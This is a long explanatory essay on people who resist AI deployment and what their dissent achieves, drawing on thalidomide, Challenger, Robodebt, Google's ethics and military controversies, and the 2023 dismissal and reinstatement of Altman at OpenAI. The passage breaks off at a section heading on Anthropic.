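# People who push back on AI deployment, and what their dissent changes

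## Who pushes back, and what counts as an effect

Opposition to building and using artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people who make it and from people who never chose to deal with it. Engineers object in meetings, decline assignments, resign, or take documents to a regulator. Students, patients, artists and residents sue, march and lobby. Opponents' demands range from withdrawing one system to having governments halt work on the most capable models, which a few companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train.

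In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) traced 43 disputes in which identifiable people made specific demands of those who build, buy or govern AI systems. People harmed directly, for example by a misleading chatbot answer or a cut in home care, mostly complained or sued. Public-interest groups took up harms that were too diffuse for one person to litigate. Unions, professional associations and groups of employees often acted before any harm had occurred. Regulators were among the challengers too, because some of them have little power to enforce their decisions. Several European data protection authorities fined the face-recognition company Clearview AI, for example, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction.

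### Roles, and the question of courage

Dissenters oppose a decision of an organisation, profession or government they belong to, while advocates press for limits from outside the organisation that decides. One person can be both in turn, as when a researcher argues against a release, loses, quits and joins a campaign. Dissenters usually know things that advocates have to find out, and they have a salary and a career to lose.

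A gatekeeper is someone whose formal approval is required before an activity may proceed. Frances Kelsey, the American drug reviewer who withheld approval from thalidomide, was one. In law the term often refers to outside professionals. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, quotes Reinier Kraakman's 1986 description of third parties who can "prevent misconduct by withholding support", and gives the example of the accountant who must sign off a listed company's annual report. The article adds that companies can weaken this check, since they can often replace an auditor whose verdict they dislike.

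A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article that much later research builds on, included former members as well as current ones, and covered "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under the employer's control. Unlike a gatekeeper, their whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice. An internal auditor, for example, may have a duty to report a fault but no power over what happens next. Near and Miceli also separated the organisation's decision on whether to halt the practice from its decision on whether to punish the person who reported it. A company can fix the fault and still dismiss the employee who found it.

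They acknowledged that what counts as wrongdoing depends on who is judging. An act that one group of employees considers illegitimate may seem correct to managers, who may know more or apply different rules. This matters for AI because many disputes concern conduct that breaks no law. An employee who thinks a lawful training run is reckless is a dissenter, but whether that employee is also a whistleblower depends on whose idea of legitimacy one adopts.

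Ethical courage means knowingly making a personal sacrifice to act on a moral judgement. Some definitions are stricter. EBSCO's reference article *Moral courage* describes a willingness to do what is right or just despite the personal consequences, and by that wording nobody could call an act courageous before knowing whether the person was right. Anderson, in *What is Courage*, requires only practical and deliberate action towards a moral end in a situation that may be dangerous, and counts risks to a career or reputation as danger. The looser definition is more useful here. It lets us call an engineer courageous for giving up a job over a danger that turns out not to exist, even though a colleague who kept quiet and risked nothing may have judged the danger correctly. What someone gives up is fair evidence of sincerity but very weak evidence about the technical question in dispute.

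### Exit and voice

The usual terms for what dissenters do come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what customers and members do when a firm, party or state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to repair it, which he called voice.

Exit gets the managers' attention but gives them little information, because a person who leaves need not explain why. Voice gives them more, but it takes time, often needs several people to act together, and exposes those people to reprisals. In the book, Hirschman treated exit as generally no burden, except to the loyal, and voice as typically a burden. He revised this in a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, arguing that the burden of voice can sometimes turn into a benefit, because some people value taking part in a cause for its own sake.

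The two responses tend to weaken each other. A researcher who resigns can speak to journalists without asking permission, but no longer sees the test results or sits in the meeting where managers set the release date. Those who leave first are often those who cared most, so the staff who remain object less. In Hirschman's own example, the most demanding parents at a failing public school move their children to private schools. The public school then loses the people most likely to push for improvements, and officials may even welcome the drop in complaints.

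Voice also delays exit. People who believe they can still win the argument have a reason to stay, and loyalty, which Hirschman uses to mean attachment to the organisation, keeps them there longer. An employee can so go on objecting for years while doing the work they object to.

Exit and voice help each other in one situation, when a person the organisation badly needs threatens to leave. The threat gives force to what the person says. Once the person has left, that force has to come from somewhere else. City Ethics, writing about local government, holds that a resignation has little or no effect on a poor ethical climate unless the person who resigns makes powerful use of "voice after exit". Few manage this on the scale of Jacob Coxon, whose posts on leaving Anthropic reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the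 dangers of AI development* (2026).

### Where a decision can still go either way

Opponents can try to slow AI at five main points, and different people decide at each.

The earliest point is the start of a training run, the months of computation that produce a new model. The company's executives make this decision, and some have set written conditions for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. Training also needs data centres, which require land and permits, and this gives local residents and councils some influence over a technology they otherwise cannot affect. Pi and colleagues mention activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri. In one Missouri case, non-disclosure agreements had kept elected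 representatives from telling residents about the project.

Before OpenAI releases a model, a Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards. The group can recommend approving deployment, or ask for further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes a board committee that receives briefings on the safety evaluations of major models and shares oversight with the full board.

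A third point comes when a supplier signs a customer. The supplier's executives decide whether to sell, and the buyer, often a ministry, a police force or an employer, decides whether to use the product. The timing of a protest matters here. Pi and colleagues report that Google's Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government prevents the company from withdrawing its services, so employees who protested after the signing were asking for a withdrawal that the contract had already ruled out.

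Legislatures decide on laws, and regulators and courts then settle what those laws mean in practice. A law can also affect the earlier decisions. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Courts can also overturn laws. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provisions under which the state of Hesse ran a police data-analysis system, after five years of pressure from civil society groups.

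The last point is a treaty, which governments negotiate and sign and national parliaments usually have to ratify. It does not bind states that stay out. A treaty could cover every company in every member state at once, which no resignation can do. But it needs the consent of many governments, and any important one can delay the others.

### Five things that can happen

Almost nobody in these disputes stops a system directly. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) defines the abandonment of a harmful system as a decision "made from above", usually "due to calls from below". Dissenters and advocates can change what the people in charge decide, and the result for the project takes one of five forms.

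Dissent may stop a project. In 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had set students' grades in A-levels, the main school-leaving examinations, after the students protested. Pi and colleagues argue that the reversal was fast because the harm was immediate, everyone could see who had caused it, and teachers' own assessments were available as a replacement.

The project may be delayed, for example while testers run further checks, or it may go ahead under conditions. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, restricted minors' access to its chats under pressure from the press and regulators, before any of the families' lawsuits had reached a result.

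An AI deployment that meets pushback may move to another supplier. If one company declines the contract, a competitor may take it and provide much the same product. A public body may also drop a system, only for a similar one to appear elsewhere.

Fifth and last, the project may go ahead unchanged while the issue reaches the public agenda. Pi and colleagues place the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in training among the "minimal or unresolved" outcomes, because the demand was broad and the harms lay in the future. This kind of outcome is easy to dismiss or exaggerate, because public attention can help bring about a later law or fade within a month, and it is hard to tell at the time which will happen.

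These effects can follow one another in a single dispute, and none of them is good or bad in itself. Chappidi and Singh (2026) point out in *To Build or Not to Build?* that abandoning a project can spare people a system that does not work, but can also deprive them of a well-designed one that ran into practical trouble.

### How much of it was the dissenter's doing

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, one week before release, that a new customer-service model gives out other customers' addresses when asked in Portuguese. The tester reports the fault, and fixing it takes five weeks, so the release is four weeks late.

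The tester's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tester, which may not be the apparent four-week delay. If a second team had planned the same test for three days later, it would have found the fault then, and both the repair and the release would have happened three days later than they did. In that case, the tester sped up the release by three days. If nobody else would have looked, the company would have shipped the fault on time, so the tester delayed the release by four weeks and prevented the model from revealing addresses.

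Suppose instead that the managers want to release anyway and the tester refuses to sign the report, but a colleague signs it the next morning. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else does the work that a dissenter refuses or stops. Here it is nearly complete, because the refusal delayed the company by only one night. Replaceability would be much lower if no one else on the staff could run the test, which is why scarce skills matter. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) discusses the researcher Haydn Belfield's argument that high demand for AI talent and its limited supply have given AI workers bargaining power. Companies can be replaceable too, since a rival may sell a similar model to the same customers even if the whole company holds back.

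Durability is how long a change stays in force. If the company repairs the fault but trains a new version six months later and skips the Portuguese test, the tester's success may have lasted only those six months. Formal victories can be just as fragile. In Idaho, an opaque formula cut people's disability benefits. They won a settlement in 2017 that required the state to replace the formula, but by 2026 the state still hadn't finished. Attaching a probability to each step turns such considerations into a rough formula for expected delay, though the probabilities are nearly always guesses because nobody can observe what would have happened without the tester.

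### The cases that nobody recorded

The best-known dissenters are mostly people who were proved right or who reached a large audience. People who raised a false alarm, or who objected once in a meeting and then gave up, leave few records. We therefore can't conclude from the famous cases alone that dissenters are usually right or that speaking out usually gets results.

Systematic collections reduce this selection bias but do not remove it. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, but it could include only cases that someone had already documented. Pi and colleagues concede that their reliance on public sources favours high-profile incidents over quieter ones.

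Chappidi and Singh examined 91 abandoned AI systems in a public database of incidents and controversies, and found that organisations had dropped 77 of them (85 percent) only after deployment. Ethical concerns played a part in 81 of the 91 cases. They then surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects of their own that had been abandoned, most often because of ordinary development problems. The survey is tiny and the two sets of cases differ in kind, but the contrast suggests that the public record exaggerates the share of projects that end over ethics, and that an objector may get credit for stopping a project that was already failing for lack of data.

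The same practitioners reported five systems that went ahead even though they thought their organisations should have dropped them. The published record contains very few such cases. It also contains very few of the opposite kind, in which an engineer informally persuades a manager and the company never builds the system. Leaving out the failures makes dissent look more effective than it is, while leaving out the informal successes makes it look less effective. No one has good figures for the size of either omission.

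## Objecting from inside, with and without the power to stop

Frances Kelsey, the drug reviewer, and Roger Boisjoly, a rocket engineer, each argued that something was not yet safe enough to go ahead, though neither could prove it was dangerous. Kelsey's objection held for more than a year, while the one Boisjoly and his colleagues raised held for about two hours.

### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

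Kelsey joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, in August 1960. A month later she received an application from the drug company Merrell to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. In an oral history published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors assigned her the application because she was new and they expected a sleeping pill to be no trouble.

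The agency had sixty days to act on an application. If it raised no objection in that time, even because it forgot, the company could start selling the drug. Reviewers could declare an application incomplete and list what was missing, and a new sixty-day period began when the company resubmitted. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* credits Barbara Moulton, a former FDA officer who had testified to the Senate against the agency, with telling Kelsey about this option.

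Three people reviewed the file, and a serious gap in any one of their fields was enough to hold it up. The chemist found mistakes in the translations from German. The pharmacologist asked whether animals had tolerated large doses only because they absorbed so little of the drug. Kelsey, who examined the human studies, thought that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to science. On 10 November 1960, just before the deadline, she sent Merrell a letter listing the deficiencies.

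Merrell's contact man, Joseph Murray, telephoned and visited repeatedly. The company wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, its best season for sedatives. It had five tons waiting in American warehouses, according to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018). In January 1961 Murray complained to Kelsey's superiors and asked for a different reviewer, but they kept her on the case. Warsh adds that Kelsey worked as part of a team, which popular accounts of one woman against a corporation tend to omit.

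In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their hands and feet after long use of thalidomide. Murray had seen the letter too but had not mentioned it. Kelsey asked for more safety data. She also asked for evidence about use in pregnancy, because several other drugs had recently harmed fetuses and newborns. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy, and offered to put a warning on the label. That September the company brought in researchers who had worked with thalidomide to argue for it. By Kelsey's account, they stopped criticizing the FDA when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data.

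On 30 November 1961 Murray phoned the FDA to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing the drug over a possible link to birth defects. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised. She said her objections had been "really on theoretical grounds" and rested on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Merrell formally withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

The repeated letters kept thalidomide off the American market for about a year when it could have been on sale. Patients still received it, because Merrell had sent it to more than 1,000 doctors for what the company called clinical trials, which did not then need prior approval. FDA staff later found about seventeen affected births in the United States and traced roughly half of them to pills obtained abroad.

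News of this distribution ended a five- or six-year fight over drug law, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in 1962. The law required companies to show the FDA why they believed a drug was safe before testing it on people, and it required doctors to obtain patients' consent. It also ended automatic approval and required evidence that a drug worked.

### The night before the Challenger launch

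On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the temperature at the launch site might drop to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed hot gas inside the boosters' joints, and rubber springs into place more slowly when it is cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had written to Bob Lund, the company's vice-president for engineering, the previous July to warn him that failing to fix the seals would lead to an explosion, according to the Online Ethics Center.

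The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the evening from testimony. In a conference call that began at about 8:45 p.m., the engineers showed NASA that more soot had leaked past the seals on the coldest launch so far, at 53°F (12°C), than on any other. Lund recommended that NASA not launch below that temperature.

NASA's managers disputed the reasoning, pointing out that soot had also escaped on a flight at 75°F, so temperature could not be the whole explanation. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule the night before a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle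 until April.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said that management had to decide and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided among themselves. At about 11 p.m. they rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody replied. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

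Hardy's remark implies that Thiokol could have stopped the launch. Its engineers could not, because only managers spoke for the company, and the Commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly accepted this arrangement, testifying that managers were entitled to hear an engineer's advice and then decide. Kelsey, by contrast, signed her own letters to Merrell, which was not a customer of her agency.

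The burden of proof also differed. According to the FDA, American law required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety. Scientific American says that Kelsey would have had to prove harm to reject a drug outright, but calling the file incomplete left Merrell to fill the gaps. At Thiokol the burden shifted during the evening. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, and he said the company had always been in the opposite position before. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that such a proof was impossible. Five of the seals had held even on the fatal flight, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

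Better evidence does not explain why Kelsey succeeded. The engineers had seen soot, "jet black" in Boisjoly's words, on recovered boosters, in the joints they were worried about. Kelsey knew of no deformed child until news came from Germany.

NASA did have a formal way to stop a launch. After a seal was damaged in 1985, the agency placed a "launch constraint" on later flights. Mulloy had the authority to impose the constraint and to waive it, and he waived it for six flights in a row before the accident. The officials above him who made the final decision to launch didn't know about the constraint, the waivers, or the argument with Thiokol.

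### Robodebt: warnings that did not travel

Warnings can also fail because they never reach the people who could act on them. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, used automated data-matching to find welfare recipients who might owe the government money. It involved no machine learning, but it is among the best-documented cases of officials objecting to an automated decision system.

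The calculation spread a person's yearly earnings, as recorded by the tax office, evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The yearly total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. The recipient would have to find old payslips to disprove this, which meant that, as at Thiokol, the burden of proof had moved to the party least able to meet it.

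The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and Prime Minister Albanese quoted those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the report was published.

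In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. A different department, Human Services, was developing the scheme. The budget proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officers of the other department who were preparing that proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 after a public outcry. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct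 and said it lacked the admissible evidence to refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution.

The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and the scheme resumed after a pause. The Ombudsman was an outside body with a legal mandate, but it relied on the departments it was checking for information. The scheme stopped only after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging broke the law. The lawyers in 2014 had made much the same point, but their position made them easier for senior officials to ignore.

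Staff who handled the debts had objected too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people and retired in mid-2017 with her warnings unheeded, The Canberra Times reported. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, knew the original proposal was misleading but "chose to stay silent", as quoted in The Northern Daily Leader. Campbell was one of the four people the anti-corruption body later cleared under its narrower legal test. *Calls for 'blinkered' robodebt officials to face music* (Wong, 2024) reported that a separate inquiry had found 97 breaches of the public service code by 12 current and former officials.

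Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern how government handles warnings. Departments should attach legal advice to the budget proposals they circulate. If they leave advice in draft, they should record the reasons within three months, so that nobody can suppress an unwelcome opinion by never finalising it. Managers should have a process for answering frontline staff, and the government should consider a body to audit automated decisions. These measures would not have let Taylor stop a debt notice, but they would have made it harder for her superiors to say later that they had not known.

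### Ethics staff and engineers in AI companies

Most AI companies employ people who examine products and advise on them, much like the Thiokol engineers did. These employees rarely have the power to stop a product. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with about two dozen technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for practices that their organisations did not yet follow.

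These workers described three obstacles. Teams worked towards launch dates, so an ethical review looked like a delay. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and metrics seldom capture the harm that a product avoids. Companies also reorganised teams so often that staff kept losing the contacts they relied on to get things done. Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, and a larger one for people from marginalised groups.

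In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, across five continents and well beyond the big technology firms, about what troubled them in their work and what they felt able to do about it. Their concerns ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Even engineers with scarce skills often felt unable to resolve their concerns, because their finances or immigration status were insecure or because the company's incentives discouraged it. Widder and colleagues concluded that training people to recognise ethical problems does little good unless they also have the power, especially the collective power, to act on them.

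Chappidi and Singh's 2026 survey, in which practitioners listed five systems that went ahead against their judgement, fits this picture. But all three studies rely on volunteers, who may be more frustrated than their colleagues, and the researchers could not check whether the objectors had been right. The studies describe well how objections fail but provide almost no evidence of how often they do.

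### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team. In 2020 they wrote a paper with outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from text on the internet. Managers asked Gebru to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off. Gebru and Google disagree about most of what happened next.

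Gebru said she asked Google who had criticised the paper and why, and offered to discuss a leaving date if the company would not meet her conditions. In December 2020, while she was on holiday, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. She said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Google also cited an email she had sent telling colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless.

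Jeff Dean, who then headed Google's AI research, said that Gebru had submitted the paper a day before the external deadline, although internal review required two weeks. Reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Dean said that she had set conditions for staying, and that Google had declined them and respected her decision to leave. Colleagues replied that the company had seldom enforced the two-week rule. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologised for how the departure had affected staff and promised a review.

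Mitchell defended Gebru in public and used a script to search her own work messages for evidence of how Google had treated her colleague. Google locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying she had broken security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

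Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether Google punished the two women for their criticism. Both sides could be partly right, since the women may have broken rules that Google rarely enforced. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* came out in March 2021 and became one of the most cited critiques of language models. Google changed its procedures for reviewing research and for handling departures. In May it presented LaMDA, a new conversational language model. The researchers lost their jobs but were able to publish their criticism of the technology. They had no say over whether Google built it.

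### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors had far more power than any ethics team. Their non-profit board controlled the company's commercial arm, and their legal duty was to OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no board seat. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship and resigned the same day.

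The board gave almost no further explanation. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk. By 22 November Altman was set to return. Two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board, and Sutskever lost his seat.

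WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the new board, reported in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode is therefore more useful as a test of whether a body with undisputed legal power over an AI company can enforce an unpopular decision than as an example of directors vetoing a dangerous system.

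Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, revealed more about how the board decided to remove Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for the case, Sutskever said that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until Altman's allies no longer dominated the board. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he conceded that he had not checked some of it with the people concerned. He thought the process had been rushed because the directors were inexperienced. He said they also discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis.

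On this evidence, the directors may have had serious grounds that they failed to explain, or they may have acted on second-hand complaints that a slower inquiry would have tested. Either way, they made it easy for staff to assume the worst.

The decision collapsed mainly because the board could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his successor, and Microsoft was ready to employ the whole staff and carry on. The employees were in effect using the threat of exit against the directors, far more successfully than most dissenters do. Merrell had no comparable way around the FDA. It could not legally sell thalidomide to Americans through another company, and if every Merrell employee had threatened to resign, the drug would still have lacked approval. Kelsey had also told Merrell in writing what was missing, so her superiors had something specific to defend when the company complained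 about her.

### A binding veto, and who can replace its holder

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that AI ethics fails because it produces knowledge without authority. They propose committees that could halt the transfer or deployment of research if it meets conditions set in advance, such as a credible risk of surveillance abuse or military use. The committees could not veto inquiry or publication. They would decide collectively, hear appeals and protect members from retaliation, and people exposed to the technology would have the same voting power as technical experts.

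A small model illustrates their reasoning. If n organisations share responsibility for a project and each coordinates with the next with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is αⁿ⁻¹/n. With the default values of six organisations and α = 0.95, this is about 13 percent. In the second part of the model, institutions that hold back lose funding to less scrupulous rivals, and under the default values restraint settles at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a veto raises enforceable responsibility to 100 percent and restraint to whatever level the rule sets.

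The model gives a clear account of why voluntary restraint erodes, but it isn't evidence that vetoes work, because it assumes that any veto is obeyed. OpenAI's board had that kind of power on paper, as did the NASA manager who kept waiving his own launch constraint.

A veto can be weak because whoever appoints the veto holder can usually replace that person, as listed companies can replace an awkward auditor. A company that sets up an ethics committee can choose agreeable members, decline to renew a stubborn one or abolish the committee in a reorganisation. Rules against retaliation help a member who can prove a dismissal was retaliatory, but they do little for one whose term isn't renewed.

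Sahoo and colleagues' best precedent, the review board for research on human subjects, partly answers the objection. American institutions that receive federal research money must have these boards, a rule that followed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Researchers may not start a study without the board's approval. The university appoints the members, so the objection applies here too. But a university that lets its board become a formality can lose its federal funding, and the people who decide on that penalty don't work for the university. Sahoo and colleagues admit that boards vary in quality, that institutions sometimes capture them, and that they consider only risks to the people in a study. An AI committee would also have to consider risks to everyone else.

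A weaker alternative leaves the decision with the company and lets outsiders check it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how independent reviewers could judge whether a company follows its own safety rules. By 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised such reviews. Under the paper's more ambitious options, the company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. The reviewers would not judge whether the rules were strict enough, and a company free to choose its reviewer can choose another next time. Robodebt also suggests that reviewers who see only what the organisation hands over can end up approving the practices they should have caught. The paper suggests interviewing staff and examining technical systems directly, which would at least make concealment harder.

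Strong vetoes that put the burden of proof on the applicant will sometimes block useful things, and the people who would have benefited seldom find out. The thalidomide story tends to obscure this. Murray argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, because an overdose rarely killed. Kelsey granted that there was "a grain of truth" in this. Had the drug been as harmless as Merrell believed, the same letters would have kept a safer sedative from patients until the company produced good studies.

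The burden of proof would be harder to define for AI. A drug reviewer can ask for a trial in a stated group of patients, but there is no agreed test showing that a general-purpose model is safe in all the uses people will find for it. An ethics committee could therefore call the evidence for almost any model incomplete, or be talked into calling it complete. A workable veto would need a written list of the evidence a developer must supply and a holder whom the developer can neither appoint nor dismiss. In practice, this points to a public regulator rather than a committee inside the company.

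## Refusing military work

In 1985 and 1986 thousands of American scientists promised not to take money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. They could not veto the programme, only decline the work. Refusing work hurts the buyer only if the skills are scarce, replacements are slow to arrive and no rival takes the contract. If a project needs ten specialists and the country has twelve, three refusals leave it one person short, but if the country has two hundred, the manager can easily find replacements.

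### The pledge against Star Wars

Physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois started the pledge. By May 1986, when they announced the results, about 3,700 professors and senior researchers had signed, along with about 2,800 graduate students and junior researchers. The signers included more than half the faculty of the country's twenty leading physics departments.

The signers argued that no defence could be reliable enough to protect the American population, that trying to build one would speed up the arms race, and that SDI money would bring secrecy into university laboratories. They also did not want to lend the programme their institutions' names, because its managers wanted well-known universities on board to impress Congress.

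David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, had more specialised knowledge to withhold. In 1985 he joined a panel advising SDI's managers on the computers that would run the shield, for $1,000 a day. He resigned that June and sent eight short essays explaining why, which he later published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He thought that nobody could write this particular program and have good reason to trust it, though he did not object to military work in general.

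Parnas argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the Soviet Union would decide what both looked like and could change them without notice. No one could test the system realistically without a nuclear war. Large programs contain faults that show up only in use, and engineers normally fix them over months, but this battle might last less than an hour. Extra safety margins, the usual remedy in other kinds of engineering, would not help much, because a small error in a program can have enormous effects. Parnas concluded that none of the proposed solutions, including AI and mathematical proofs of correctness, would be enough.

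The other panel members stayed and disagreed with him. They reported that the software was feasible if planners gave up tight central coordination and let groups of weapons fight largely on their own. They conceded that the existing designs had neglected the software.

The pledge did very little to deprive SDI of labour. SDI's research office said it had thousands of applications from academics, and most of the programme's money went to weapons laboratories and aerospace companies anyway. The pledge's effect on SDI's reputation is harder to judge. Congress repeatedly gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, and its critics there could cite the physicists and Parnas, but they were also worried about the budget deficit and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed, and nobody ever built the shield.

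### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had more leverage when they objected to Project Maven in 2018. The Pentagon had started Maven in 2017 to develop software that could find vehicles, people and buildings in drone video, because its analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google supplied machine-learning tools and expertise under a subcontract. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling chief executive Sundar Pichai that Google "should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 eventually signed, and about a dozen employees resigned. Google said the software only flagged images for humans to review.

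On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would finish the contract, which ran until March 2019, but not renew it. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out building weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. He said Google would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

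The timing favored the protesters. Google was competing hard for scarce machine-learning researchers, and the contract was worth only a reported $9 million at the start. Giving it up cost the company almost nothing that year, though some managers had hoped it would lead to far larger contracts.

The Pentagon continued the project after losing Google as a supplier. Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the armed forces, took over much of the work, and other contractors did parts of it. Palantir's product, the Maven Smart System, grew from an aid for video analysts into software that commanders use to find and select targets. In 2024 the company won a $480 million contract for it. It is not publicly known how long the handover from Google took, so it is unclear how much the protest delayed the project.

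Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when it deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI development and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. In April 2026 Google signed an agreement that reportedly lets the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 600 employees had asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse classified work.

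Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also tried to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes lobbying Jeff Dean, seeking support from prominent AI researchers at a conference, and writing directly to the chief executive. Turner drafted a framework for the company, but nobody evaluated it. Senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in, but it then quietly signed the deal. Hassabis later maintained that the company's AI principles had not changed.

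The employees' demands in 2026 resembled those of 2018, but their bargaining position was worse. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems, so the military would have had other models to use if Google refused. Google had also shown it would punish protesters, dismissing about 50 people in 2024 after sit-ins against the Nimbus contract with Israel.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

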